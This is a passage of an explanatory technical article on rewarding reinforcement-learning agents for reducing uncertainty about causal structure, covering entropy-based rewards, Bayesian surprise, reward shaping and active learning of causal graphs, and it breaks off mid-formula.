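# Rewarding an agent for reducing its uncertainty about cause and effect

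## What are an intrinsic reward, a causal belief and ambiguity?

A learning agent, such as a robot or a program that plays video games, often starts out not knowing what causes what in its surroundings. Its designers can encourage it to find out by adding a second reward to the one it gets for its task. The agent computes this second reward from its own uncertainty about cause and effect, so that it tries actions that would reduce that uncertainty. "Ambiguity-reducing exploration" describes this practice but is not an established name. Researchers write of information gain, causal curiosity or epistemic uncertainty, depending on their field.

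### Rewards from outside and from within

The underlying method is reinforcement learning, and Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is the standard introduction. At each step the agent is in some state, such as its position in a maze and what it is carrying. It takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. The agent adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, usually with a discount that multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, for some γ between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to judge its actions by the rewards alone.

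That is enough when rewards come often, but not when they are sparse. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) illustrates this with the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player moves between rooms and scores only on finding an object or reaching an exit. An agent that explores by making an occasional random move will almost never produce the long, specific sequence of moves that earns the first points, and until it earns some it has nothing to learn from. Designers can write extra rewards by hand for the steps along the way, but this takes expert knowledge and often produces unexpected errors. In a maze, properly rewarding each step towards the goal requires knowing the shortest path, which is what the agent was supposed to find.

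An intrinsic reward avoids the handwork. The agent computes it from its own experience or beliefs, for example from how rarely it has visited a state or how badly it predicted what came next. The reward for the task is then the extrinsic one. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

r = r_ext + β · r_int

The weight β determines how much exploration counts relative to the task. Designers typically set it by hand, and its value matters a good deal. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), agents without a bonus learned to avoid falls, ran out of time and never reached the goal, while agents with a bonus fell more often and succeeded. But on a task called MysteryPath, a 3.3-fold increase in the weight completely destroyed performance.

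An intrinsic reward changes as the agent learns, so in general no fixed policy is optimal, as Aubret and colleagues point out. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends intrinsic rewards that fade to zero by themselves once the agent understands its surroundings. Designers can also reduce the intrinsic reward's weight over time.

### Causal graphs, and what watching cannot settle

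A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. In the standard version, no path of arrows leads back to where it started. An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of only observing it. Setting X to the value x is written do(X = x).

Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, count any model as causal if it distinguishes intervening from observing. The probability of Y after seeing that X = x, or p(y | x), can differ from the probability of Y after setting X to x, or p(y | do(x)). In their example, the students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades. Seeing a student finish quickly is a reason to expect a good grade, but it does not follow that a struggling student should work less, because aptitude may explain both the speed and the grade.

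Even without a hidden factor like aptitude, several causal graphs can fit the same observations equally well. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) shows this with three variables. The table lists the paper's four graphs and adds what happens when someone sets the middle variable, Z.

| Graph | What watching shows | What setting Z changes |
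|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | X and Y go together, but not among cases with the same Z | Y only |
| X ← Z → Y | X and Y go together, but not among cases with the same Z | X and Y |
| X ← Z ← Y | X and Y go together, but not among cases with the same Z | X only |
| X → Z ← Y | X and Y do not go together, except among cases with the same Z | neither |

Observation can identify the last graph but cannot distinguish among the other three, which belong to the same Markov equivalence class. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) explains that no statistical test can single out one member of the class, even with infinite observations. An intervention can tell them apart because the graphs imply different effects.

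Whether an intervention distinguishes two graphs can also depend on whether it is hard or soft. The table assumes a hard intervention, which overrides whatever normally determines Z. A soft intervention only changes how Z responds to its causes. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions* (2025) gives an example of two graphs that a hard intervention distinguishes but a soft one does not.

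All this assumes that every common cause is among the measured variables and that no two influences cancel out. If X raises Z by one route and lowers it by the same amount through another, X and Z will look unrelated. Averin and colleagues work through an example of this.

### The box with two levers

Consider a box with two levers, A and B, and a light. An agent has seen the light come on only when someone pulled both levers together. Nobody has yet pulled one lever alone. If the box works reliably, four explanations remain:

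- A alone works the light, and B does nothing.
- B alone works the light, and A does nothing.
- Either lever is enough.
- The light needs both.

The ambiguity here arises because the levers have never moved separately. Unlike in the three-variable graphs, the direction of the arrows is clear, since the light does not move the levers. An agent could learn as much by watching someone else try the levers one at a time as by trying them itself, but an agent that can act does not have to wait for someone else. Lange and Kording point out that much of the literature on causal learning concerns inference from passive observation, a harder problem that an agent able to intervene can often skip.

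A causal belief is the probability the agent gives to a causal claim, such as "A alone works the light", or to a whole causal graph. Probabilities for a full set of rival explanations, adding up to 1, form a probability distribution. Suppose the agent gives each of the four explanations a probability of 1/4. Bayes' rule states how an observation d should change the probability of an explanation h:

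P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) · P(h′)

The sum runs over all the explanations h′. The agent multiplies each explanation's probability by the probability of the observed result under that explanation, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the agent pulls both levers again, the light comes on with probability 1 under all four explanations, so each stays at 1/4 however many times the agent repeats the pull. If the agent pulls A by itself and the light comes on, "B alone" and "needs both" drop to 0, because the result is impossible under either one. The other two rise to 1/2 each.

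Shannon entropy turns the spread of a distribution into a single number, in bits:

H = −Σ p(h) · log₂ p(h)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0. For the box, each of the four explanations contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so the total is 2 bits. That is the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to single out one of four equally likely answers.

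The 2 bits depend on the starting probabilities as well as the evidence. An agent familiar with boxes in which only lever A mattered might begin with 0.7 for "A alone" and 0.1 for each of the others. After the same observations, its entropy would be about 1.36 bits.

The entropy also depends on what the beliefs are about. "Either lever is enough" and "needs both" share one causal graph, with an arrow from each lever to the light, and differ only in the rule for combining the levers. An agent that tracks only the arrows has three possible graphs, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and an entropy of 1.5 bits. It assigns probability 3/4 to lever A having any effect on the light, and the entropy of that single belief is about 0.81 bits. Anyone comparing entropies across methods has to check which quantity each method uses.

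Entropy level and entropy reduction are also easy to confuse. The entropy level is how uncertain the agent's beliefs are at a given moment, and the entropy reduction is how much that uncertainty falls after an observation. An agent that keeps pulling both levers stays at an entropy level of 2 bits, so its entropy reduction is zero. If the designer set the reward equal to the level, the agent would keep receiving a reward for this behavior, whereas it would receive none if the reward were equal to the reduction.

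### Uncertainty that data can remove

Entropy measures the amount of uncertainty but not its source. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare the toss of a coin with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. For a person who knows no Swahili, each may have an entropy of 1 bit. The person could look up the word in a dictionary, but nothing they could look up would tell them how the coin will land. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge, as with the word, is called epistemic, and uncertainty from randomness in the outcome itself, as with the coin, is called aleatoric.

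The agent's 2 bits of uncertainty about the levers are epistemic. If a loose wire made the light fail at random on one in five of the pulls that should turn it on, an agent that knew exactly how the levers worked would still have about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each of those pulls, and more practice wouldn't reduce it.

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data the learner can collect. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that a common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data removes, cannot be quite right. In Young's construction, all the training data come from one place, where the outcomes are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the outcome at another place. No amount of data from the first place carries any information about the hidden bit, but one observation at the second place reveals it exactly.

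The box has the same structure. Pulling both levers a thousand more times leaves the agent's uncertainty at 2 bits, but pulling a single lever once reduces it to 1 bit, whatever the outcome.

### Three meanings of "ambiguity"

In causal exploration, ambiguity means that the evidence so far fits several causal explanations. Developmental psychologists use the word this way. For example, in *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) gave preschoolers ambiguous evidence by having two levers on a toy always move together.

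Decision theorists use "ambiguity" differently, to mean roughly how little confidence people's information gives them in any estimate of the odds. The economist Frank Knight had distinguished risk, to which numerical probabilities apply, from an uncertainty to which they do not. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, proposed a test of this distinction using two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and the other holds exactly 50 of each. Most people Ellsberg asked did not mind which colour they bet on, but they preferred to draw from the 50–50 urn whichever colour it was. No probabilities fit those choices, because preferring the 50–50 urn for red implies that red has a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same for black, yet the two must add up to 1. Ellsberg attributed the preference to the ambiguity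 of people's information about the unknown urn.

A box can be causally ambiguous without being ambiguous in Ellsberg's sense. Suppose its maker picked one of the four designs at random, with equal chances, and told the agent this. The agent then knows the probabilities, so it faces only risk. But the evidence still fits four explanations, and the entropy is still 2 bits.

Ambiguity also has a technical meaning in active inference, a theory on which agents, including brains, choose actions that keep a quantity called expected free energy low. Ambiguity is one term in that quantity. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) defines it as the agent's average uncertainty about its future observations, given knowledge of its future states. It is high when the same hidden state can produce many different observations, which makes them a poor guide to that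 state. Agents prefer low ambiguity. In *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bird that flies to a vantage point to see where its prey is before it hunts.

An agent can take an action with low ambiguity, in this technical sense, and still learn nothing about causes. Pulling both levers on the reliable box has zero ambiguity because the light is certain to come on under all four explanations. For the same reason, the result cannot help the agent distinguish between them.

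Active inference handles this sort of learning with a separate term. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) calls it novelty, and it measures how much the agent expects to revise its beliefs about the parameters of its own model. In an example from Schwartenbeck and colleagues, an agent may be unsure whether a cup of tea has milk in it, which is uncertainty about the hidden state, or unsure what milky tea tastes like, which is uncertainty about the model. Not knowing which lever works the light is also uncertainty about the model.

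## How is uncertainty about causes turned into a reward?

To reward an agent for investigating causes, a designer has to turn the agent's beliefs about causes into a single number at each step. Researchers use at least four such numbers. In the table, pₜ(h) is the probability the agent gives to explanation h just before its action at step t, Hₜ is the entropy of those probabilities, and E[Hₜ₊₁] is the entropy the agent expects after seeing the result.

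| Reward | Formula | When the agent can compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy level | Hₜ = −Σ pₜ(h) · log₂ pₜ(h) | before acting |
| Entropy reduction | Hₜ − Hₜ₊₁ | after the result |
| Expected information gain | Hₜ − E[Hₜ₊₁] | before acting |
| Bayesian surprise | Σ pₜ₊₁(h) · log₂ [pₜ₊₁(h) / pₜ(h)] | after the result |

The simplest reward is the entropy level. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it in settings where the causal graph depends on circumstances. For instance, pushing a door opens it only if the door is unlocked. A neural network estimates the probability of every possible arrow in the graph under the agent's current circumstances, and the reward is the sum of the arrows' entropies.

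*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent can compute its entropy reduction only after it sees the result of an action. An agent that plans ahead can use expected information gain instead. It works out what it would believe after each possible result of an action and averages the resulting entropies, weighted by how probable it considers each result.

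*Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2017), a paper on how people learn causal structure, defines the value of an intervention this way. It also shows why the full calculation quickly becomes impractical as variables are added. Three variables allow 25 causal graphs, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281. If each of the five variables is either on or off, an agent can hold it on, hold it off or leave it free, and a free variable may turn out on or off. That makes 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of intervention and result, and checking each against every graph takes about 30 million calculations.

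The agent can calculate expected information gain without computing its updated beliefs. The gain equals the agent's uncertainty about the result, minus the average uncertainty it would still have if it knew the right explanation. This quantity is called mutual information. In the two-lever box, an agent about to pull A alone thinks the light has a 1/2 chance of turning on, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Each of the four explanations predicts the result with certainty, so nothing is subtracted and the gain is 1 bit. Pulling both levers has a gain of zero because the agent already knows the result. Tossing a coin also has a gain of zero, because the agent would still have 1 bit of uncertainty about the toss even if it knew the right explanation.

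### Bayesian surprise and entropy reduction

Bayesian surprise measures how much the agent's beliefs changed. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the agent's old and new beliefs. It is zero if the beliefs stayed the same and positive otherwise. Entropy reduction, by contrast, can be negative, because evidence sometimes leaves an agent less sure than before.

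An agent is unsure whether a lever controls a light or is dead, and it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the lever working. Because of a loose wire, even a working lever fails on one pull in nine. The agent pulls the lever once.

| Result | Probability | New beliefs (works / dead) | Entropy reduction | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0.8 | 1 / 0 | 0.47 bits | 0.15 bits |
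| Light stays off | 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | −0.53 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Average | | | 0.27 bits | 0.27 bits |

The two measures disagree about each result and agree on average. This is true of any experiment, and the proof is short. Write P(d) for the probability the agent gives to result d, and p(h | d) for what it would then believe about h. The expected entropy reduction is

−Σ p(h) · log₂ p(h) + Σ P(d) Σ p(h | d) · log₂ p(h | d)

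An agent's present belief is the average of its possible later beliefs, so p(h) = Σ P(d) · p(h | d). Substituting this for the p(h) in front of the first logarithm lets the two terms combine:

Σ P(d) Σ p(h | d) · log₂ [p(h | d) / p(h)]

The inner sum is the Bayesian surprise for result d, so the whole expression is the expected Bayesian surprise.

*Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) describes the relation correctly: an observation always brings information but can also increase uncertainty, and on average the information gained equals the reduction in uncertainty. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) wrongly equates the two for every update and concludes that the new beliefs always contain less uncertainty than the old. The light that stays off is a counterexample. The two-lever box would not have revealed the mistake, because the two measures are equal for every result when an agent starts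 from equal probabilities.

It is less clear whether Bayesian surprise or entropy reduction makes the better reward. If the lever is dead, the agent that saw the light stay off has improved its belief in the truth from 0.1 to 0.5. Bayesian surprise rewards that change, whereas entropy reduction penalizes it. But surprise can accumulate while an agent's beliefs swing back and forth. Suppose the light stays off on the first pull and comes on at the second. The entropy reductions are −0.53 and 1 bit, which add up to the 0.47 bits of uncertainty the agent started with. The surprises are 0.74 and 1 bit, which add up to 1.74 bits.

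The direction of the divergence also matters. The formula in the table measures the new beliefs relative to the old, as does *VIME* (2016), which uses this quantity as an intrinsic reward. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) measures the old beliefs relative to the new, and *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) attributes both versions to Itti and Baldi. When the old beliefs are measured relative to the new, the divergence is infinite whenever a result eliminates an explanation that the agent had thought possible, so one pull of lever A would earn an infinite reward.

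The equality of the averages also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule and that the averages use its own probabilities as weights. Many learning programs only approximate this. A program that always adjusts its estimates by a fixed fraction of the latest error will keep adjusting them to noise, so a reward for the amount of adjustment will never disappear. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* and found that rewards for the amount of learning can work well if each learner slows its own updates when it can make no more progress.

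### Which uncertainty counts

An agent facing the two-lever box may track the four explanations, the joint pattern of arrows, or each arrow separately, as Zhao and colleagues do. The table shows how each entropy, in bits, falls as the agent tests one lever at a time.

| What the agent tracks | At the start | After pulling A alone | After then pulling B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four explanations | 2 | 1 | 0 |
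| The joint pattern of arrows | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Each arrow separately, summed | 1.62 | 1 | 0 |

The figures are the same whether or not the light comes on. Pulling A alone therefore earns 1, 0.5 or 0.62 bits of entropy reduction, depending on the measure, and pulling B alone afterwards earns 1 bit under all three.

The first two rows differ by half a bit at the start because of uncertainty about how the levers combine. There is a probability of 1/2 that both arrows exist, and in that case the agent still has 1 bit to learn about whether either lever alone is enough. An agent that tracks only arrows gets no reward for learning this. The choice of what to track could easily change what the agent does. Suppose another puzzle nearby offers 0.8 bits for one action. An agent that looks one step ahead will start with the box if it tracks explanations, and with the other puzzle if it tracks patterns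 of arrows.

Adding up the entropies of separate arrows ignores the dependencies between them. In the box, something must work the light, so if A has no arrow then B must have one. Ignoring this constraint makes the sum 0.12 bits too high. The sum can also stay the same when the agent learns something. In a different box, each of the two levers may or may not be connected, and all four combinations are equally likely. The agent finds a note saying that exactly one lever is connected. This eliminates two combinations, so the entropy of the joint pattern drops from 2 bits to 1. But each arrow still has a probability of 1/2 on its own, so the sum stays at 2 bits.

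The sum's advantage is that it needs less memory. Five variables have 20 possible arrows between them, so an agent can store 20 probabilities instead of 29,281.

### Rewarding the level or the reduction

If the reward is the entropy level, summed over the individual arrows, an agent that keeps pulling both levers collects about 162 bits over a hundred steps and learns nothing. An agent that tests A and then B receives 1.62 bits at the first step, 1 bit at the second and nothing after that, because it has solved the box and no uncertainty remains.

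With entropy reduction as the reward, the first agent receives nothing in a hundred steps and the second receives 1.62 bits. Nor could any other behavior earn more. Each step's final entropy is the next step's starting entropy, so when the rewards are added up the intermediate values cancel:

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_T−1 − H_T) = H₀ − H_T

This is a telescoping sum, so the total depends only on how uncertain the agent was at the start and how uncertain it is at the end. The agent can't raise the total by learning slowly, or by becoming more uncertain and then recovering, because the recovery only earns back the reward it lost.

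The total also cannot exceed the starting entropy, because entropy cannot fall below zero. If the agent tracks the four explanations and each bit has a weight of β, investigating the box can never add more than 2β to its total reward. This limit depends on the number of explanations being finite. An agent measuring a continuous quantity, such as the stiffness of a spring, can keep refining its estimate, so its total has no upper limit, although each further measurement tends to add less.

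Bayesian surprise does not telescope in a single run, as the loose wire showed, but it does on average. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) credits Sun and colleagues with proving in 2011 that information gain is additive in expectation. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) likewise treat the expected undiscounted total as the expected change in a single score, negative entropy.

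An agent can earn the full reward and still be wrong. Suppose the light really runs on a timer, which is not among the agent's four explanations. The agent pulls A alone just as the timer switches the light on, then pulls B alone while the light is off. It concludes that A alone works the light, its entropy falls to zero, and it earns all 2 bits. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* discusses three criteria for choosing informative data and warns that they all assume the set of hypotheses is correct, which may be their main weakness. An observer who knew the real wiring could measure how much closer the agent had come to it, but the agent cannot. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (2011) defines information gain in this stricter way, against the true model, and therefore has the agent act on a prediction of the gain.

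### When rewarding the level still works

Rewarding the entropy level can work as well as rewarding entropy reduction. The two rewards are equal if a single visit to a place settles a question completely, because the visit removes all the entropy present on arrival. For example, in a corridor of boxes with one reliable lever each, a single pull settles whether that box's lever works. An agent rewarded for the entropy level goes to a box it is unsure about, pulls the lever because there is nothing else to do there, and moves on to the next box when the reward has gone.

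Zhao and colleagues' reward depends on the agent's circumstances and is the same for every intervention available in them, so by itself it gives the agent no reason to choose an informative one. It leads the agent into situations where the causes are uncertain, and a separate step gathers data to reduce that uncertainty. In this step, the method intervenes on a variable and compares how probable another variable's next value is with and without the intervention. It then uses the difference to adjust the probability of an arrow between the two variables.

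The two-lever box lacks this property because the agent can stay with the box and choose the one pull that reveals nothing. A question that no available action can settle is also a bad case. For example, an agent that can watch three variables but not set them may be left with the three graphs that observation cannot distinguish. At equal probabilities, these graphs have an entropy of 1.58 bits, and the agent would collect that amount as reward at every step for watching.

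This can go wrong even if the agent doesn't plan to stay ignorant. An ordinary reinforcement learner with no model of its future beliefs could learn by trial and error that the reward keeps coming when it pulls both levers together and stops after it pulls them separately.

### What discounting changes

The cancellation is exact only if a bit gained later counts as much as a bit gained now. Reinforcement learners usually discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9 and entropy measured over the four explanations, an agent that pulls A alone and then B alone earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 bits. If it first wastes ten steps pulling both levers, it earns about 0.66 bits. Without discounting, it would earn 2 bits either way, so the reward would not favor learning sooner.

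Over an endless run, the discounted sum of the reductions can be rearranged:

Σ γᵗ · (Hₜ − Hₜ₊₁) = H₀ − (1 − γ) · (H₁ + γH₂ + γ²H₃ + …)

The term after the minus sign is a weighted average of all future entropy levels, so a discounted reward for reducing entropy amounts to a penalty on the entropy level at every later step.

How far ahead the agent looks also affects what it will try. Bramley and colleagues use a greedy formula, which picks the intervention with the highest expected gain at the next step. They note that planning several steps ahead can favor a different intervention, though it made little difference in similar problems studied earlier. It can matter a lot in other cases, such as when the box is in a closed cupboard. Opening the cupboard reveals nothing about the wiring, so a greedy agent expects no gain from it. An agent with γ = 0.9 opens the cupboard because it counts the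 0.9 bits it can earn by pulling a lever at the following step.

Discounting can also break ties between policies. Viteri and colleagues construct an environment in which every policy has the same total expected information without discounting, but with any discount, the policy that asks the informative question at the start ranks highest.

### Does the reward change the best policy?

A designer who adds an intrinsic reward usually still wants the agent to do its task. Ng, Harada and Russell found in 1999 a kind of bonus that never gets in the way, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), its potential, such as how close it is to the goal. For moving from s to s′, the agent receives

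F = γ · φ(s′) − φ(s)

These bonuses telescope even with discounting, adding up to γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀) after T steps. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows, leaving −φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on what the agent does. The policy that was best without the bonus is therefore still best with it. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that intrinsic rewards may not have this form, in which case they may change which policy is best.

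In the original theorem, the potential depends only on the state of the environment, which does not include the agent's beliefs. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the theorem by adding the agent's whole history of observations to the state. A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, treats learning as a planning problem. The potential can now be the negative entropy of the agent's beliefs, which rises as the agent grows more certain. With γ = 1, the bonus is exactly the reduction in entropy. Lidayan and colleagues prove that potential-based bonuses do not change which learning strategy is best on average over the environments the agent might be in, and that no other form of bonus can guarantee this.

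A plain reward for entropy reduction can change which behavior is best for the agent. It has the potential-based form only at γ = 1, where the last term of the sum does not shrink away. The sum is then H₀ − H_T, which depends on what the agent did. An agent whose task has nothing to do with the light would still do better to investigate the levers if 2β is more than the reward it loses by pulling them. With γ below 1, the last term vanishes, but the potential-based bonus is then Hₜ − γHₜ₊₁, which is slightly more than the reduction. The table compares discounted totals for the box, again with γ = 0.9 and entropy over the four explanations.

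| Reward at each step | Pulling both levers for ever | Pulling A alone, then B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy level, Hₜ | 20 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Entropy reduction, Hₜ − Hₜ₊₁ | 0 bits | 1.9 bits |
| Shaped reduction, Hₜ − γHₜ₊₁ | 2 bits | 2 bits |

In the last row the agent has no net incentive to investigate. This follows from the theorem, which guarantees that learning about the levers is worth only what it contributes to the task. A designer who wants the agent to learn causes for their own sake should therefore use the plain reduction, even though it changes the best policy.

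Shaping can still help, because real learners are far from optimal. Lidayan and colleagues argue that common algorithms ignore the value of information, and that a well-chosen bonus makes up for this early in training. In one of their tests, only one of 100 levers gave a reward. An agent whose potential was the number of different levers tried so far tried more levers than an agent without a bonus, and still settled on the right one. A third agent, which received a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls, kept alternating between the right lever and others because it could collect that bonus forever. This bonus rewarded variety in the agent's actions rather than its beliefs, but it has the same flaw as rewarding the entropy level of the two-lever box.

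The second test used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to build enough momentum to get out. Rewarding the car directly for its distance from the bottom produced policies that avoided the goal to collect more reward. Using the current distance as a potential removed that incentive but did not speed up learning. Using the greatest distance reached so far as the potential did speed up learning, and the car still learned to reach the goal.

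The greatest distance so far is useful as a potential because it never falls. For ordinary reinforcement learning, where the aim is a good final policy, Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bounded potential that never falls will eventually leave the best policy arbitrarily close to the original one. They count information gain among the rewards that meet this condition. Strictly, negative entropy does not meet it, because a surprising result can make an agent less certain, as when the light stayed off. A designer could fix this as in Mountain Car, by basing the potential on the lowest entropy reached so far, so that the agent is rewarded only for new lows.

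Another approach converts an existing intrinsic reward automatically. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives methods that turn any reward function into a form that preserves the best policies in tasks divided into episodes. A closely related method cancels all of an episode's bonuses at its last step. Lidayan and colleagues consider this inappropriate when the bonus stands for information, because what an agent has observed keeps some value after the episode ends. For example, an agent that worked out the levers in one episode still knows how they work in the next.

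## How does active learning choose the experiment that best separates causal graphs?

Statisticians scored experiments by expected information gain long before anyone used it to reward an agent. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed a measure, based on Shannon's entropy, of the information an experiment provides. It starts from the experimenter's existing beliefs, expressed as a prior probability distribution, and values an experiment by how much uncertainty the result should remove on average. Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. Statisticians now use the measure widely, including to design experiments, according to Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer's *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2010).

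In machine learning, a program that chooses its own data is doing active learning. Two papers from 2001 applied the idea to causal graphs: Tong and Koller (2001), in *Active Learning for Structure in Bayesian Networks*, and Murphy, in *Active Learning of Causal Bayes Net Structure*. In both, the program can set variables as well as watch them. Murphy's version repeats three steps:

1. Give each candidate graph a probability, based on the data so far.
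2. For each possible intervention, work out how probable each result is and how uncertain the program would be after seeing it.
3. Carry out the intervention with the lowest expected uncertainty, and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

This amounts to choosing the intervention with the highest expected information gain, with whole causal graphs as the rival explanations.

Interventions need special handling in both prediction and updating. To predict what happens when someone sets a variable, the program deletes every arrow pointing into that variable, because its usual causes no longer determine it. When the program updates its probabilities, it does not count the forced value as evidence about how the variable normally behaves. For example, knocking out a gene gives no evidence about how often the gene is normally off.

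### Three graphs that fit the same observations

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences among their variables, including those that hold only among cases with the same value of some other variable. Around 1990, Verma and Pearl showed that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a place where arrows from two variables point to a third and no arrow connects the first two.

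The four three-variable graphs introduced earlier, here with Y in the middle, all connect the same pairs. Only X → Y ← Z has a v-structure, so observation can rule it out. That leaves the chain X → Y → Z, the reverse chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z. If these three are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits.

The table shows what each intervention would reveal, assuming enough repetitions to see clearly which variables respond.

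| Intervention | If X → Y → Z | If X ← Y ← Z | If X ← Y → Z | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set X | Y and Z respond | nothing responds | nothing responds | 0.92 bits |
| Set Y | Z responds | X responds | X and Z respond | 1.58 bits |
| Set Z | nothing responds | X and Y respond | nothing responds | 0.92 bits |

Setting Y gives a different result under each graph, so it removes all the uncertainty. Setting X produces a response with probability 1/3, which identifies the chain. Otherwise nothing responds, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains about the other two graphs. The expected remaining uncertainty is 2/3 of a bit, so the expected gain is 0.92 bits. A program that starts with X instead of Y therefore needs a second experiment two times in three.

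Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines proved in *N-1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* that, with perfect data and more than two variables, N − 1 experiments are enough when each randomizes at most one variable. Three variables therefore need at most two experiments. One is enough here because observation has already ruled out 22 of the 25 possible graphs.

Real effects are rarely so clear. Suppose each variable is on half the time when nobody interferes, and matches its direct cause nine times out of ten. In a single trial, switching Y on then gains about 0.27 bits, and switching X on gains about 0.13. Y is still the better choice, but the program will need many trials of either kind.

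The starting odds also need to be chosen carefully, because observation cannot correct them within an equivalence class. Some fast algorithms give equal weight to every ordering of the variables from causes to effects. The fork fits two orderings (Y, X, Z and Y, Z, X) and each chain fits only one, so the fork starts with a probability of 1/2 and each chain with 1/4. A program can also start from equal odds and wrongly come to favour one graph from observation alone. Herlau (2022), in *Active learning of causal probability trees*, found that most settings of the prior in that kind of model have this effect. Both Murphy and Herlau chose priors that keep equivalent graphs equally probable under purely observational data.

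### Too many graphs to list

Three variables form three pairs, and each pair can have an arrow in either direction or none, which makes 27 combinations. Two of them are loops, which leaves the 25 graphs counted earlier. For ten variables, Murphy gives about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs. The number of possible results also doubles with each added on-off variable, so nobody computes the exact score for more than a handful of variables.

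Tong and Koller reduced the computation by scoring arrows separately. For each pair of variables, their program tracks the probabilities of the three possibilities, and it chooses the intervention that should most reduce the sum of the pairs' entropies. In the three-graph example, the sum starts at 1.84 bits. Setting Y removes all of it and setting X removes 1.17 bits, so the ranking is the same as before. The program also searches over orderings of the variables instead of graphs, and ten variables have only about 3.6 million orderings. They reported that active learning substantially reduced the number of observations the program needed.

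Murphy thought the sum of entropies was intuitive but less well justified than the entropy of the whole graph. Herlau's comparison on a collection of real cause-and-effect pairs doesn't test this, because each problem has only two variables and two candidate directions, so the entropy of the one arrow is the entropy of the whole graph. The comparison instead tests Herlau's other change, which was to score interventions by the expected increase in the log odds of the true hypothesis rather than by entropy. Herlau's method needed 15 to 19 interventions on average to find the right direction, while a version of Tong and Koller's needed 25 to 28 and random choice 26 to 31. The entropy score did hardly better than chance, which is odd, and Herlau calls a similar result on simulated data somewhat surprising.

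Murphy kept the entropy of the whole graph but replaced the full list of graphs with a sample drawn by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts from some graph and repeatedly proposes to add, delete or reverse one arrow. It tends to accept changes that make the graph more probable given the data, but sometimes accepts ones that make it less probable. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, the program visits each graph in proportion to its probability. A few hundred visited graphs can then approximate the whole distribution.

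Murphy tested this on three standard networks, with 5, 8 and 12 variables, and let the program intervene on at most two variables at once. On the two smaller networks, the active learner found the structure much faster than a learner that intervened at random or one that only observed. On the largest, it did no better than the random learner, which Murphy attributed to too little sampling. In the 8-variable network, the learner that only observed was at first slightly better than the others at predicting what would happen without intervention, even though its graph was wrong. It was worse at predicting the effects of interventions, especially those that set several variables at once.

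### Scoring an experiment without simulating it

Even with sampled graphs, the program has to simulate many possible datasets for each candidate intervention and calculate how each dataset would change the probabilities of the graphs. In *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure*, Zemplenyi and Miller (2021) found a way to skip this step.

They treat an experiment as a question in the game Twenty Questions. If the experimenter could repeat an intervention without limit, the noise would average out, and the result would show exactly which group of graphs contains the true one. The graphs within a group would remain indistinguishable. If G is the unknown graph and f(G) is the group that contains it, the uncertainty after many repetitions approaches

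H(G) − H(f(G))

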